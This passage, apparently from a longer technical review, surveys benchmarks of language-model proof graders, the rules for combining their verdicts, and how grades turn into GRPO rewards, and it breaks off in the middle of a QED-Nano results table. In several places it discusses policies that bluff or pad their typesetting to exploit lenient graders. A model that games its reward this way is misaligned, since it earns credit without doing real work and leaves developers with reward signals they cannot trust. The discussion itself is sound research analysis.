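IMO-GradingBench, a companion to IMO-ProofBench, contains 1,000 expert-marked proofs written entirely by models. While preparing for the 2025 IMO, Luong and colleagues had experts mark many solutions from internal models to the 30 harder problems, then kept roughly equal numbers in each of the four grades. The grader sees only the problem and the solution and has to name the grade, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

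OpenAI's o3 gave the right grade most often, 54.0% of the time. The version of Gemini Deep Think that won a gold medal at the IMO came third, at 50.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3% of the time. Deep Think had the smallest mean absolute error, 18.4% of the scale or about 1.3 points, so its wrong grades were evidently nearer the right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was about 2.1 points. Even a perfect grader would have an error of 3.9%, because it would have only four grades to represent eight different marks. Neither accuracy nor mean absolute error shows whether the models, all from 2025, were too generous or too strict.

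The same paper reports a much better result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Luong and colleagues used it to build an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, which also gets a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its marks for 14 public models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

The extra material probably helps, but these correlations are based on each model's average over 30 problems, not its marks for individual proofs. If a grader's errors are random and typically 2 points in size, the error in a 30-problem average is only about 0.4 points, while the models range from very weak to gold-medal standard. Overmarking every model by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation. On 170 internal systems the correlation was lower, at 0.87, perhaps because systems from one project differ less in ability.

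Average grades matter for ranking models, but training rewards each answer individually. On the 840 solutions from the public models, ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" and "partial", the two lowest grades, and this distinction determines whether an early attempt gets any credit. Luong and colleagues found that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical mistakes and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. They recommend that humans check any individual grade that has to be accurate.

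### False positives in right-or-wrong verdicts

Models look best when they only have to say whether a proof is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues tested them on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time on a single attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote of five attempts, about as often as two humans agree. On a single attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them 85.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 matched them 61.4% of the time, below the 64% that rejecting every proof would score.

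These are again 2025 models, and accuracy doesn't distinguish accepting flawed proofs from rejecting correct ones. GPT-5 misgraded about 31 proofs. If all of them were flawed proofs that it accepted, its false-positive rate was about 17%. If all were correct proofs that it rejected, its false-positive rate was zero, but it rejected about 30% of the correct proofs. Policies trained on graders with these two error patterns would learn very different things.

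Giving the models a known correct solution changed their accuracy by less than 5 percentage points either way, whereas on Trojan-Bench the solution and scheme together made a large difference to some graders. That fits Mahdavi and colleagues' suggestion that progress is harder to judge than completeness. Models were also mostly worse at judging their own proofs, which is a reason for caution about having the policy grade itself during training. For instance, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and 85% to 88% of other models' proofs.

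On university-level mathematics, model graders err toward leniency. For QEDBench, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking proofs by five models, usually with two experts per problem and a third to settle disagreements. Gonzalez and colleagues then had seven models mark the same proofs, with a pass mark of 0.9. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and all seven models passed more.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False-positive rate |
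|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but about one in five of its verdicts was wrong. Out of every 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8, so the mistakes mostly cancelled out in the pass rate. It failed 12.3% of the proofs that experts passed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best grader overall, with a correlation of 0.69 and a mean absolute error of 0.13, or about 0.9 points on the 7-point scale, but it still passed more than a third of the proofs that experts failed.

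The bias also depends on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average, equivalent to 2.5 points out of 7. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think that in complex analysis the models penalized proofs for omitting standard steps that the experts accepted, while in combinatorics the arguments often looked rigorous but weren't. Subtracting one fixed amount from every score would therefore make grading worse in some fields.

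The models were still lenient when asked for a plain pass or fail, so the number of grades wasn't the cause. GPT-5.2 Pro's behaviour also changed little when Gonzalez and colleagues gave it a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without derivation. Its correlation with the experts, who had marked under the ordinary rubric, went from 0.69 to 0.67. If it had enforced the stricter rules, its marks should have moved further from theirs. Two of the seven models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The effect was weak (correlations of about 0.16), but a policy can easily add typesetting without improving the proof.

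QEDBench compares models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with much older ones. The most extreme leniency came from the older models, so newer graders might do better. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix, so a grader shouldn't fail a proof over notation.

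| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most lenient of these five, accepting nearly all the valid proofs and most of the invalid ones. It was also the second-best of the eleven proof writers that Kong and colleagues tested at undergraduate level, so skill at writing proofs doesn't guarantee strict grading. GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs and accepted about a quarter of the invalid ones.

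These rates are worse than those on the Open Proof Corpus, partly because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept only the proofs on which a smaller model's verdicts varied across several attempts. The rates are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary batch of proofs. They may be more accurate late in training, when the policy's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

The last column uses a stricter test. A second model compared each grader's explanation with the experts' analysis, and a rejection counted only if the explanation matched well enough. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an adequate explanation. For about 18% of the invalid proofs, it reached the right verdict but missed or misdescribed what was wrong. That may do no harm when every failed proof gets a reward of 0, but partial credit depends on where the proof breaks down.

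## Choosing what the grader sees and how verdicts are combined

A developer can get more accurate marks from a language model without training it, by choosing which model to use, what to show it besides the proof, how strictly to tell it to mark, how many times to run it and how to combine the results. Ma and colleagues tried all of these on ProofBench, their set of 435 expert-marked proofs. The 145 problems come from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Most of the proofs were poor, with an average mark of 2.38 out of 7 and a median of 1.

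Two experts independently marked 41% of the proofs and came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time, which is about as much agreement as we can expect from a grader. The experts could consult a model's judgment while marking, which may have moved their marks slightly closer to those of the graders under test.

### The model and its context

Six models marked the proofs under four conditions. They received the problem and proof either alone or with the reference solution, the marking scheme, or both. The table gives each model's mean absolute error, with its bias in brackets.

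| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
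| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model matters much more than the context, and the context much more than the instructions. The first comparison is doubtful, because DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme was more accurate than o3 without one, and the scheme cut DeepSeek-R1's error by 1.5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models in any column. But a model has to be good enough to use the scheme. Llama 3.1 70B, which they tested separately, was about 3.2 points off even with one.

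The reference solution was much less useful than the scheme. Adding it to the scheme raised the marks every grader gave by 0.3 to 0.8 points and made all of them less accurate except o3, which improved because the scheme alone had made it too harsh. Perhaps a grader that sees the full solution fills in the gaps in the attempt, as a generous reader would for answer C in the example about p² − 1, but the study didn't test this.

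Without either document, o3 bunched its marks towards the middle. Ma and colleagues found that it gave about 1.7 points more to proofs worth 0 to 2, and 0.8 points fewer to proofs worth 5 to 7, than it did with both documents. The same pattern appeared when they sorted by difficulty. On problems that o3 itself could barely solve, it marked 1.4 points higher without the documents.

They then read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of o3 disagreed most, by at least 4 points. Of these, 80% were polished but had a fundamental logical error. One, which o3 itself had written for a 2022 Putnam problem, relied on an inequality that fails when certain numbers are larger than 1 in absolute value. With the documents, o3 spotted the error and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

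This suggests that a grader without context would reward a policy for good presentation, especially early in training, when few of its proofs are any good. To test graders on weaker policies, Ma and colleagues collected proofs from two small models. About 70% of the proofs deserved 0. DeepSeek-R1's marks for these proofs were off by an average of 3.65 points without context and 0.75 with both documents. Even the results without context may overstate graders' accuracy, because 92 of ProofBench's 145 problems came out before o3's cutoff date and its training data could include their solutions.

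On Trojan-Bench, whose proofs are damaged copies of correct solutions, context made most graders more lenient instead. ProofBench's proofs are closer to what a policy produces when it can't solve a problem.

The choice of grader also depends on which model wrote the proofs. Given both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, DeepSeek-R1's only 0.45 too high, and o3's slightly too low. This is partly because Gemini's proofs are easy to overrate. DeepSeek-R1 scored them 0.96 too high and o3 scored them 0.31 too high, but Gemini overrated them more than either did.

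### Strict and generous instructions

Ma and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for graders that had both documents. The normal set tells the grader to use the marking scheme as a guide, to match the steps of a proof that takes a different but valid route to equivalent checkpoints, and to credit only claims that the proof justifies. The strict set tells the grader to follow the scheme literally and penalise departures. The basic set gives hardly any guidance.

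Strict instructions lowered the marks that o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This made o4-mini and Gemini more accurate, because they had been too lenient. It made o3 less accurate, because o3 had not been too lenient. But all three became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. Gemini's ranking agreement with the experts fell from 0.53 to 0.48. A developer who looked only at the average error would choose strict instructions for Gemini, and might end up with a worse reward for GRPO.

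Studies of students' work suggest the opposite. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models mark 28 students' answers to a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. A strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. A generous prompt allowed partial credit for valid ideas despite poor notation or presentation, but did not allow the grader to infer missing reasoning.

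The generous prompt reduced the average error per question for all six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 2.48 points to 1.88, and its error on students' total marks fell from 12.7 to 8.0. However, the correlation between its totals and the human markers' dropped from 0.58 to 0.34, so its marks were closer on average but a worse guide to which students had done better. Sapkota and Murshed added the generous prompt after preliminary runs with the strict one had looked too harsh, and they used only one exam, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

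*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows more clearly how this harshness arises. Graduate teaching assistants, undergraduate teaching assistants and a grader built on o3-mini each chose rubric items for 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a Princeton course. The two groups of assistants chose the same item for the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time, but only 33% on the last part, which depended on earlier ones.

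Often the model found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the humans did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

Two differences could explain why graders are too harsh on students and too generous to models. The first is in how the answers are written. A student may have the right idea but write it down badly, whereas a language model can write a confident, well-organised proof that depends on a false claim. A grader that relies heavily on how explicit and complete an answer looks will undermark the student and overmark the model.

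The second difference is in what the human markers reward. A course instructor wants to know whether the student understood the material, while an olympiad marker gives nothing for a plausible idea without a proof. None of these studies gave the same grader both kinds of answer, so this explanation is untested. But a policy in training produces model-written answers, so the proof studies are the better guide. Telling the grader to be generous with partial reasoning would probably make its worst errors worse.

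### Running the grader several times

Marks vary from one run to the next. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof, with both documents and the normal instructions, and compared three ways of combining the five marks.

| Marks used | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Ranking agreement within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run (average of five) | 0.981 | 75.5% | 0.509 |
| Mean | 0.940 | 69.7% | 0.578 |
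| Median | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.540 |
| Most common mark | 0.926 | 75.6% | 0.523 |

The median version, called ProofGrader, had the lowest error in the study, 0.926. The mean had the smallest share of grades within one point of the experts' grades, probably because it can be fractional. If the five marks are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 and the experts gave 4, the median is one point off and the mean is 1.2 off. Yet the mean ranked proofs best, since its fractions separate proofs that would otherwise tie, so it may well be the better choice for GRPO.

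The gains are small because repeated runs share most of their mistakes. Asking the model to judge the proof right or wrong and list the proof's mistakes before giving a mark raised o3's grading error from 0.96 to 1.07, although it helped o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 a little.

ProofGrader marked 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were off by 2 points or more. The proofs that got too much credit included:

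- an answer by o3 with all the sections and lemmas that the scheme expected, built on a false claim about which pairs of numbers satisfy the condition;
- an answer by DeepSeek-R1 that asserted that a function is never negative, which has simple counterexamples. ProofGrader treated this as a missing justification;
- an elaborate argument by Gemini that never checked that certain paths don't cross, which the whole proof needed.

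The undercredited proofs were often untidy. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote wrong equations, started again and reached a correct proof. A human marker would grade the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the early errors against it. In another, a single wrong conclusion lost points at several checkpoints and then triggered a general deduction, so an answer with substantial progress got 0. ProofGrader also undermarked a sound geometry proof by o3 because one mislabelled point made every later step look unproved.

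### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

To test whether better marks help pick better proofs, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025 and had experts mark all 464. For each problem, each grader then picked the proof it scored highest out of the 16. By the experts' marks, ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 out of 7. Always picking the proof the experts scored highest would have averaged 4.62, and a grader that could only answer correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the experts.

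Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer scale, because a binary grader can't tell a proof worth 5 from one worth 7 if it accepts both. A binary grader can also reject a mostly correct proof. On problem 4 of the 2025 IMO, experts gave one proof 6 points. According to their conference poster, the binary grader rejected it because of a wrong inequality and a false side claim, while the fine-grained grader also gave it 6.

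However, this comparison overstates the value of the finer scale because ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five runs, while neither of the binary graders tested had a scheme. When o3 gave marks from 0 to 7 with no context, its choices were significantly worse than when it had a scheme.

ProofGrader also beat two methods in which o3 compares proofs in pairs. For 16 proofs, a knockout takes 15 comparisons and comparing every pair takes 120. This is good evidence that a well-informed grader can find the best proof in a batch, but weaker evidence about training, where the policy also learns from the marks given to the other 15.

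### Mean, majority and minimum

If three runs give a proof 6, 6 and 1, the mean is 4.3, the majority mark is 6 and the minimum is 1. The minimum is right if the third run found a fatal error that the others missed, but the majority mark is right if the third run misread the proof.

In the simplest case, graders only accept or reject, and taking the minimum verdict means that one rejection fails the proof. Suppose each grader accepts 10% of flawed proofs and 90% of sound ones. If three graders make their mistakes independently, all three will accept a flawed proof 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and a sound one about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Majority voting requires only two acceptances, so it accepts 2.8% of flawed proofs and 97.2% of sound ones.

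But graders don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose a single grader accepts 10% of flawed proofs, and 5% of flawed proofs are convincing enough to fool every grader. The single grader then accepts about 5.3% of the remaining flawed proofs, and adding graders only helps with those.

| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted if errors are independent | Flawed proofs accepted if 5% fool every grader | Sound proofs accepted |
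|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 97% |
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 5.0% | 73% |

Adding more graders of the same kind would never bring the middle column below 5%, and each added grader would cause more sound proofs to be rejected. Fewer sound proofs would be lost if the graders tended to reject the same ones, such as those that use an unusual method.

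On a hard problem, the 5% of flawed proofs that all three graders accept can outnumber the sound proofs. If 5 of 100 attempts are sound, a single grader accepts about 4.5 sound proofs and 9.5 flawed ones. Requiring all three graders to accept leaves 3.6 sound and 4.8 flawed, so more than half of the rewarded proofs are still wrong. Majority voting does slightly better here, with 4.9 sound and 5.5 flawed.

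Majority voting looks good in this example only because each grader rejects most flawed proofs. Voting makes a grader's more common verdict even more common, so it hurts when the grader usually misses an error. If a grader catches a subtle error only 30% of the time, a single run accepts the proof 70% of the time, and a majority of three accepts it 78% of the time. Taking the minimum of the three verdicts, which rejects the proof if any run does, lowers the acceptance rate to 34%.

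### Rejecting a proof for one error

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that graders are usually more likely to miss an error than to notice it, so one credible report of a flaw should be enough to reject a proof. On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, majority voting hardly improved the verdicts however many runs they used, while rejecting a proof if any run found an error improved them steadily as they added runs. MaxProof, a proof-writing project, also combines verdicts by taking the lowest.

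One study compared three ways of checking a proof. The simple version checks the whole proof several times in parallel. The second splits the proof into short passages and runs one check focused on each. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as a check finds an error. With three rounds, this takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and obviously bad proofs need only one. The progressive version gave the best results for the computation used.

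GPT-5 mini, checking all 1,000 proofs once, accepted 91.7% of the fully correct ones and about 34% of the others, a figure inferred from the combined score that Huang and colleagues report. The progressive version accepted 85.0% of the fully correct proofs and 18.4% of the others. If the seven checks had been independent repeats of the first, they would have accepted only 54% of the correct proofs and about 0.05% of the flawed ones. The comparison is rough because the later checks looked at parts of the proof, but it suggests that the checks shared many of their mistakes, both in accepting flawed proofs and in rejecting correct ones.

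Some of the sound proofs that the method rejected weren't sound. Huang and colleagues read up to 20 such rejections per model:

| Grader | Critical error that the human markers missed | Minor error | Invented error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers were checking their own method's verdicts, so a review by outside experts would be more convincing. Still, the difference between the models is large enough to be believable. Taking the minimum score across runs mostly catches real mistakes when the grader is strong, but with a weak grader it picks whichever run imagined a flaw. A developer who can only afford a small grader should probably not use the minimum.

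They also had Gemini 3 Pro write proofs for the 2025 IMO problems, revising after each rejection and stopping when a proof passed. They marked the results by hand. The model scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the progressive version, which used about a quarter less computation than the twelve checks. These scores come from one run on six problems, and the score on problem 5 fell in both versions with checking.

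All of this concerns whether a proof is complete. For partial credit, taking the lowest grade has a drawback that Huang and colleagues didn't need to consider. If one run counts the same flaw twice and gives 0 to an answer worth 3, that 0 becomes the reward, and real progress earns no more in GRPO than an empty answer. A developer could use the lowest grade to decide whether a proof deserves a 7 and the mean to grade the rest, but neither study tried this.

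### Searching over the grades

MABGrader, the method of Ospanov and colleagues, treats each mark from 0 to 7 as an option to test. A language model first writes a justification for every mark. The same model then rates how fair one mark and its justification are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program converts this rating to a reward between 0 and 1.

The program tries each mark once. In every later round t, it picks the mark g with the highest value of

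μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where μ_g is the average reward for that mark so far, N_g is the number of times the judge has rated it, and c is a constant, which they set to 0.25. The second term is a bonus for marks that the judge has rarely looked at. This is a standard solution to what statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others.

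Suppose the judge first rates the case for a mark of 3 at 5 out of 5 and the case for a mark of 4 at 4 out of 5, which become rewards of 1 and 0.75. The program tests the mark of 3 again, and this time the judge rates its case only 3 out of 5, a reward of 0.5. The average reward for the mark of 3 drops to 0.75 and its bonus to 0.38, for a total of 1.13. The mark of 4 has an average of 0.75 and a bonus of 0.54, for a total of 1.29, so the program tests it next. After sixteen rounds, most of the tests have gone to the few marks that are hard to choose between.

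On Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues compared this with a majority vote of sixteen runs using ProofGrader's prompt. Agreement with the experts (kappa) rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Kimi K2.5's bias fell from +2.21 to +0.20, while its root-mean-square error fell only from 2.84 to 2.65. Its grades were no longer systematically generous, but they were still usually far from correct. This makes them only modestly better as a reward, because a policy would still gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to its progress.

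MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which most research questions don't have, because the justifications and the judge's ratings both refer to them.

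## Turning a grade into a training reward

The training method compares each mark with the marks for other attempts at the same problem before using it to update the policy. GRPO's formula for this comparison cancels some grading mistakes and magnifies others, so a grader's average error is a poor guide to how well a policy will learn from that grader.

### The formula

Suppose the policy writes several attempts at a problem and R_i is the mark for attempt i. GRPO converts each mark into an *advantage*:

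A_i = (R_i − R̄) / s

Here R̄ is the group's average mark and s is its standard deviation, the square root of the average of (R_i − R̄)². Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, and a larger advantage has a larger effect. The usual version also limits each step. In the form that *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives for training on rubric scores, changing an answer's probability beyond a set proportion in one update brings no extra reward.

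GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of an attempt. If a model earns 3 points for a sound lemma and then bluffs the rest of the proof, training reinforces the bluff along with the lemma. Training won't discourage bluffing unless the model scores higher by stopping after the lemma and saying that the proof is incomplete.

### Four groups of marks

The table applies the formula to four groups, each with four attempts at one problem.

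| Group | Marks | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four incomplete proofs, graded right or wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| The same proofs with partial credit | 1, 1, 3, 5 | 2.5 | 1.66 | −0.90, −0.90, 0.30, 1.51 |
| The same, with the third proof overrated | 1, 1, 6, 5 | 3.25 | 2.28 | −0.99, −0.99, 1.21, 0.77 |
| Four nearly equal marks | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.025 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

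When all four attempts get the same mark, whether 0, 3 or 7, the formula divides 0 by 0. Developers add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid this, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a study of training on rubric scores, about a quarter of the groups met the paper's condition for too little spread.

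With partial credit, the policy learns to write more proofs like the fourth and fewer like the first two. There is some evidence that this makes otherwise useless groups usable for training. *ARBOR* (2026) describes training for models that answer questions by searching for information. When the reward depended only on the final answer, many groups had the same reward for every attempt. Adding rubric scores produced different rewards within 32% to 42% of those groups, and in most of the groups that changed, every attempt had failed. But different rewards don't show that the marks were accurate, since a grader that picked marks at random would produce them in nearly every group.

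### Constant and uneven leniency

If a grader is two points too generous to all four proofs, their marks become 3, 3, 5 and 7. The average also rises by 2, so the distances from it stay the same and the advantages are still −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Multiplying every mark by the same positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, states both as general properties of the formula. A grader that squeezes every mark towards the middle of the scale therefore does less damage than its average error suggests, because GRPO stretches the marks out again, although GRPO also stretches the grader's random errors by the same factor.

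A grader that adds two points wherever it can cannot raise the grade of a complete proof, which is already at the top of the scale. If experts would give four attempts 1, 1, 3 and 7, this grader gives them 3, 3, 5 and 7. The complete proof's advantage falls from 1.63 to 1.51, and the third attempt's rises from 0 to 0.30.

Uneven leniency does much more harm. Suppose the third proof reads well but asserts its hardest step without proving it, and the grader gives it 6 when it deserves 3. Its advantage becomes 1.21, the highest in the group, while the advantage of the better fourth proof drops from 1.51 to 0.77 although its grade hasn't changed. If the third proof were empty and deserved 0, correct grading would give it an advantage of −0.91, so a grade of 6 would make training strongly encourage a proof it should strongly discourage.

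In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this knock-on effect in real training by having the same grader score groups of answers to open-ended questions twice. Differences between the two sets of scores shifted the advantages of the whole group together, and the model updates computed from the two sets of advantages could even point in opposite directions. Averaging several runs of the grader can reduce these differences. But if a grader overrates fluent writing in every run, the test would miss it because both runs would agree.

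The errors on ProofBench fit the harmful pattern. Ma and colleagues found that when o3 marked proofs without a reference solution or a marking scheme, the ones it misjudged most were usually polished but fundamentally wrong. Two equally poor attempts could therefore get very different marks depending on how they were written.

### Small differences

In the last row of the table, one proof scores a tenth of a point more than the others and gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a complete proof would get if the other three scored 0. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage can exceed the square root of G − 1, where G is the number of attempts in the group, so 1.73 is also the most that any attempt in a group of four can get. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard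 deviation, which gives 1.5 instead of 1.73 in both cases and so doesn't solve the problem.

Marks like 3.1 are common when a developer averages several runs of the grader. The average of five runs ranked proofs best on ProofBench, but one run that gives a 4 instead of a 3 raises a proof's average to 3.2. If the other three proofs in the group have 3.0, that proof gets the full advantage of 1.73. Whole-number marks don't prevent this, since 3, 3, 3 and 4 give the same advantages as 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. A one-point difference may be a real improvement or noise, and the formula gives the same advantage in either case.

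*RAGEN-2* (2026) makes this point mathematically. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the lower bound on the noise in its updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Problems where all attempts score about the same therefore produce the least reliable updates.

Developers have several remedies. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three methods treat the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO drops groups in which it is zero. Without the division, the advantages in the last row of the table shrink to −0.025 and 0.075, while the grade of 5 in the partial-credit group has an advantage of 2.5. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when rewards were finely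 graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise.

When training a model to write proofs, the Chinese company MiniMax discards any group whose spread falls below a threshold (*MaxProof*). This filter removes small real improvements along with noise because it can't distinguish them.

Neither remedy helps with the overrated proof. The filter keeps the group 1, 1, 6, 5 because its grades vary widely, and without the division the empty proof still gets 2.75 while the better one gets 1.75.

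### Getting stuck on partial credit

Even accurate partial marks can slow learning. If a group scores 0, 0, 0 and 3, the 3 gets an advantage of 1.73, the same advantage a complete proof would get in its place. If the policy then learns to earn those 3 points nearly every time, its groups score 3, 3, 3 and 3, all the advantages are 0, and the policy is stuck at 3 instead of 0.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies this effect with a simpler task, where an answer must satisfy two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When the model was much more likely to satisfy one constraint than both, partial credit could make it settle for half-right answers, and it could learn both constraints faster with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases, one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, and the model could learn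 both quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

For proofs, this suggests that partial credit is most useful when complete proofs are so rare that an all-or-nothing reward gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. Once the policy sometimes finishes, the reward for a finished proof needs to stay well above the reward for a good unfinished one. Hugging Face's version of the QED-Nano training program, the *QED Math Environment*, converts the 0 to 7 mark into a normalised reward and lets developers set score thresholds. The conversion doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, but a threshold can. For example, if only marks of 6 or more earned a reward, the group 1, 1, 3, 5 would go back to four zeros.

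*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training, recommends rewarding intermediate steps only where each step can be checked independently. A marking scheme partly meets this condition because it gives separate points for claims such as "the sequence is bounded", but a language model still has to judge whether the attempt proved each claim.

### How Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano

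Qu and colleagues used imperfect partial marks to train QED-Nano, which has 4 billion parameters compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. They took their roughly 5,000 training problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum and from the official solutions of national and international contests. To keep test problems out of the training data, they excluded everything from 2025 competitions and searched for close matches with the test problems.

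The difficulty of each problem was estimated from 128 attempts by the base model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Problems were removed if the model scored 0.7 or more or never succeeded. Most of the remaining problems were hard for it but not impossible.

Speed mattered most in choosing the grader, because a slow one holds up the whole training run. They compared candidates on how well each reproduced a proof's mark relative to the average for its problem, because GRPO ignores a constant shift in the rewards for a problem. On 438 human-marked solutions from MathArena, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B did best with strict instructions, with an average error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.36 to 1.57 for the other four sets of instructions. Strict instructions had made larger graders worse at ranking proofs on ProofBench, so the best instructions probably depend on the grader.

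They also tested graders on solutions to 60 of their training problems, using Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the standard. GPT-OSS-20B was off by 1.19 points and GPT-OSS-120B, six times its size, by 1.16. Adding a reference solution made both slightly worse, so they left it out. These errors are large for GRPO, since a typical one is bigger than the difference between a 3 and a 4. The comparison also has no baseline, such as the error of a grader that gives every proof the same mark, so it's hard to tell how informative the marks were.

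Before reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues trained the model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. This improved its proofs but also made it ramble, often for hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), especially when a proof was going wrong. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of attempts hit the length limit before finishing.

They then ran GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. They had also tried 4 and 8, but with 16 only 2% to 3% of problems had no successful attempt. To let the model work for longer than one attempt allows, they had it write in stages, and a second model summarised its progress before each new stage. A copy of the model card on the site of FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, lists 150 training steps of 64 problems each, or about 150,000 attempts in total. The run took four days on 12 machines with eight graphics processors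 each, and the grader needed only one of those machines.

### Where the gains came from

Qu and colleagues tested the model after each stage on two sets of proof problems and on IMO-AnswerBench, whose questions have checkable final answers. The scores are percentages.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation training | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
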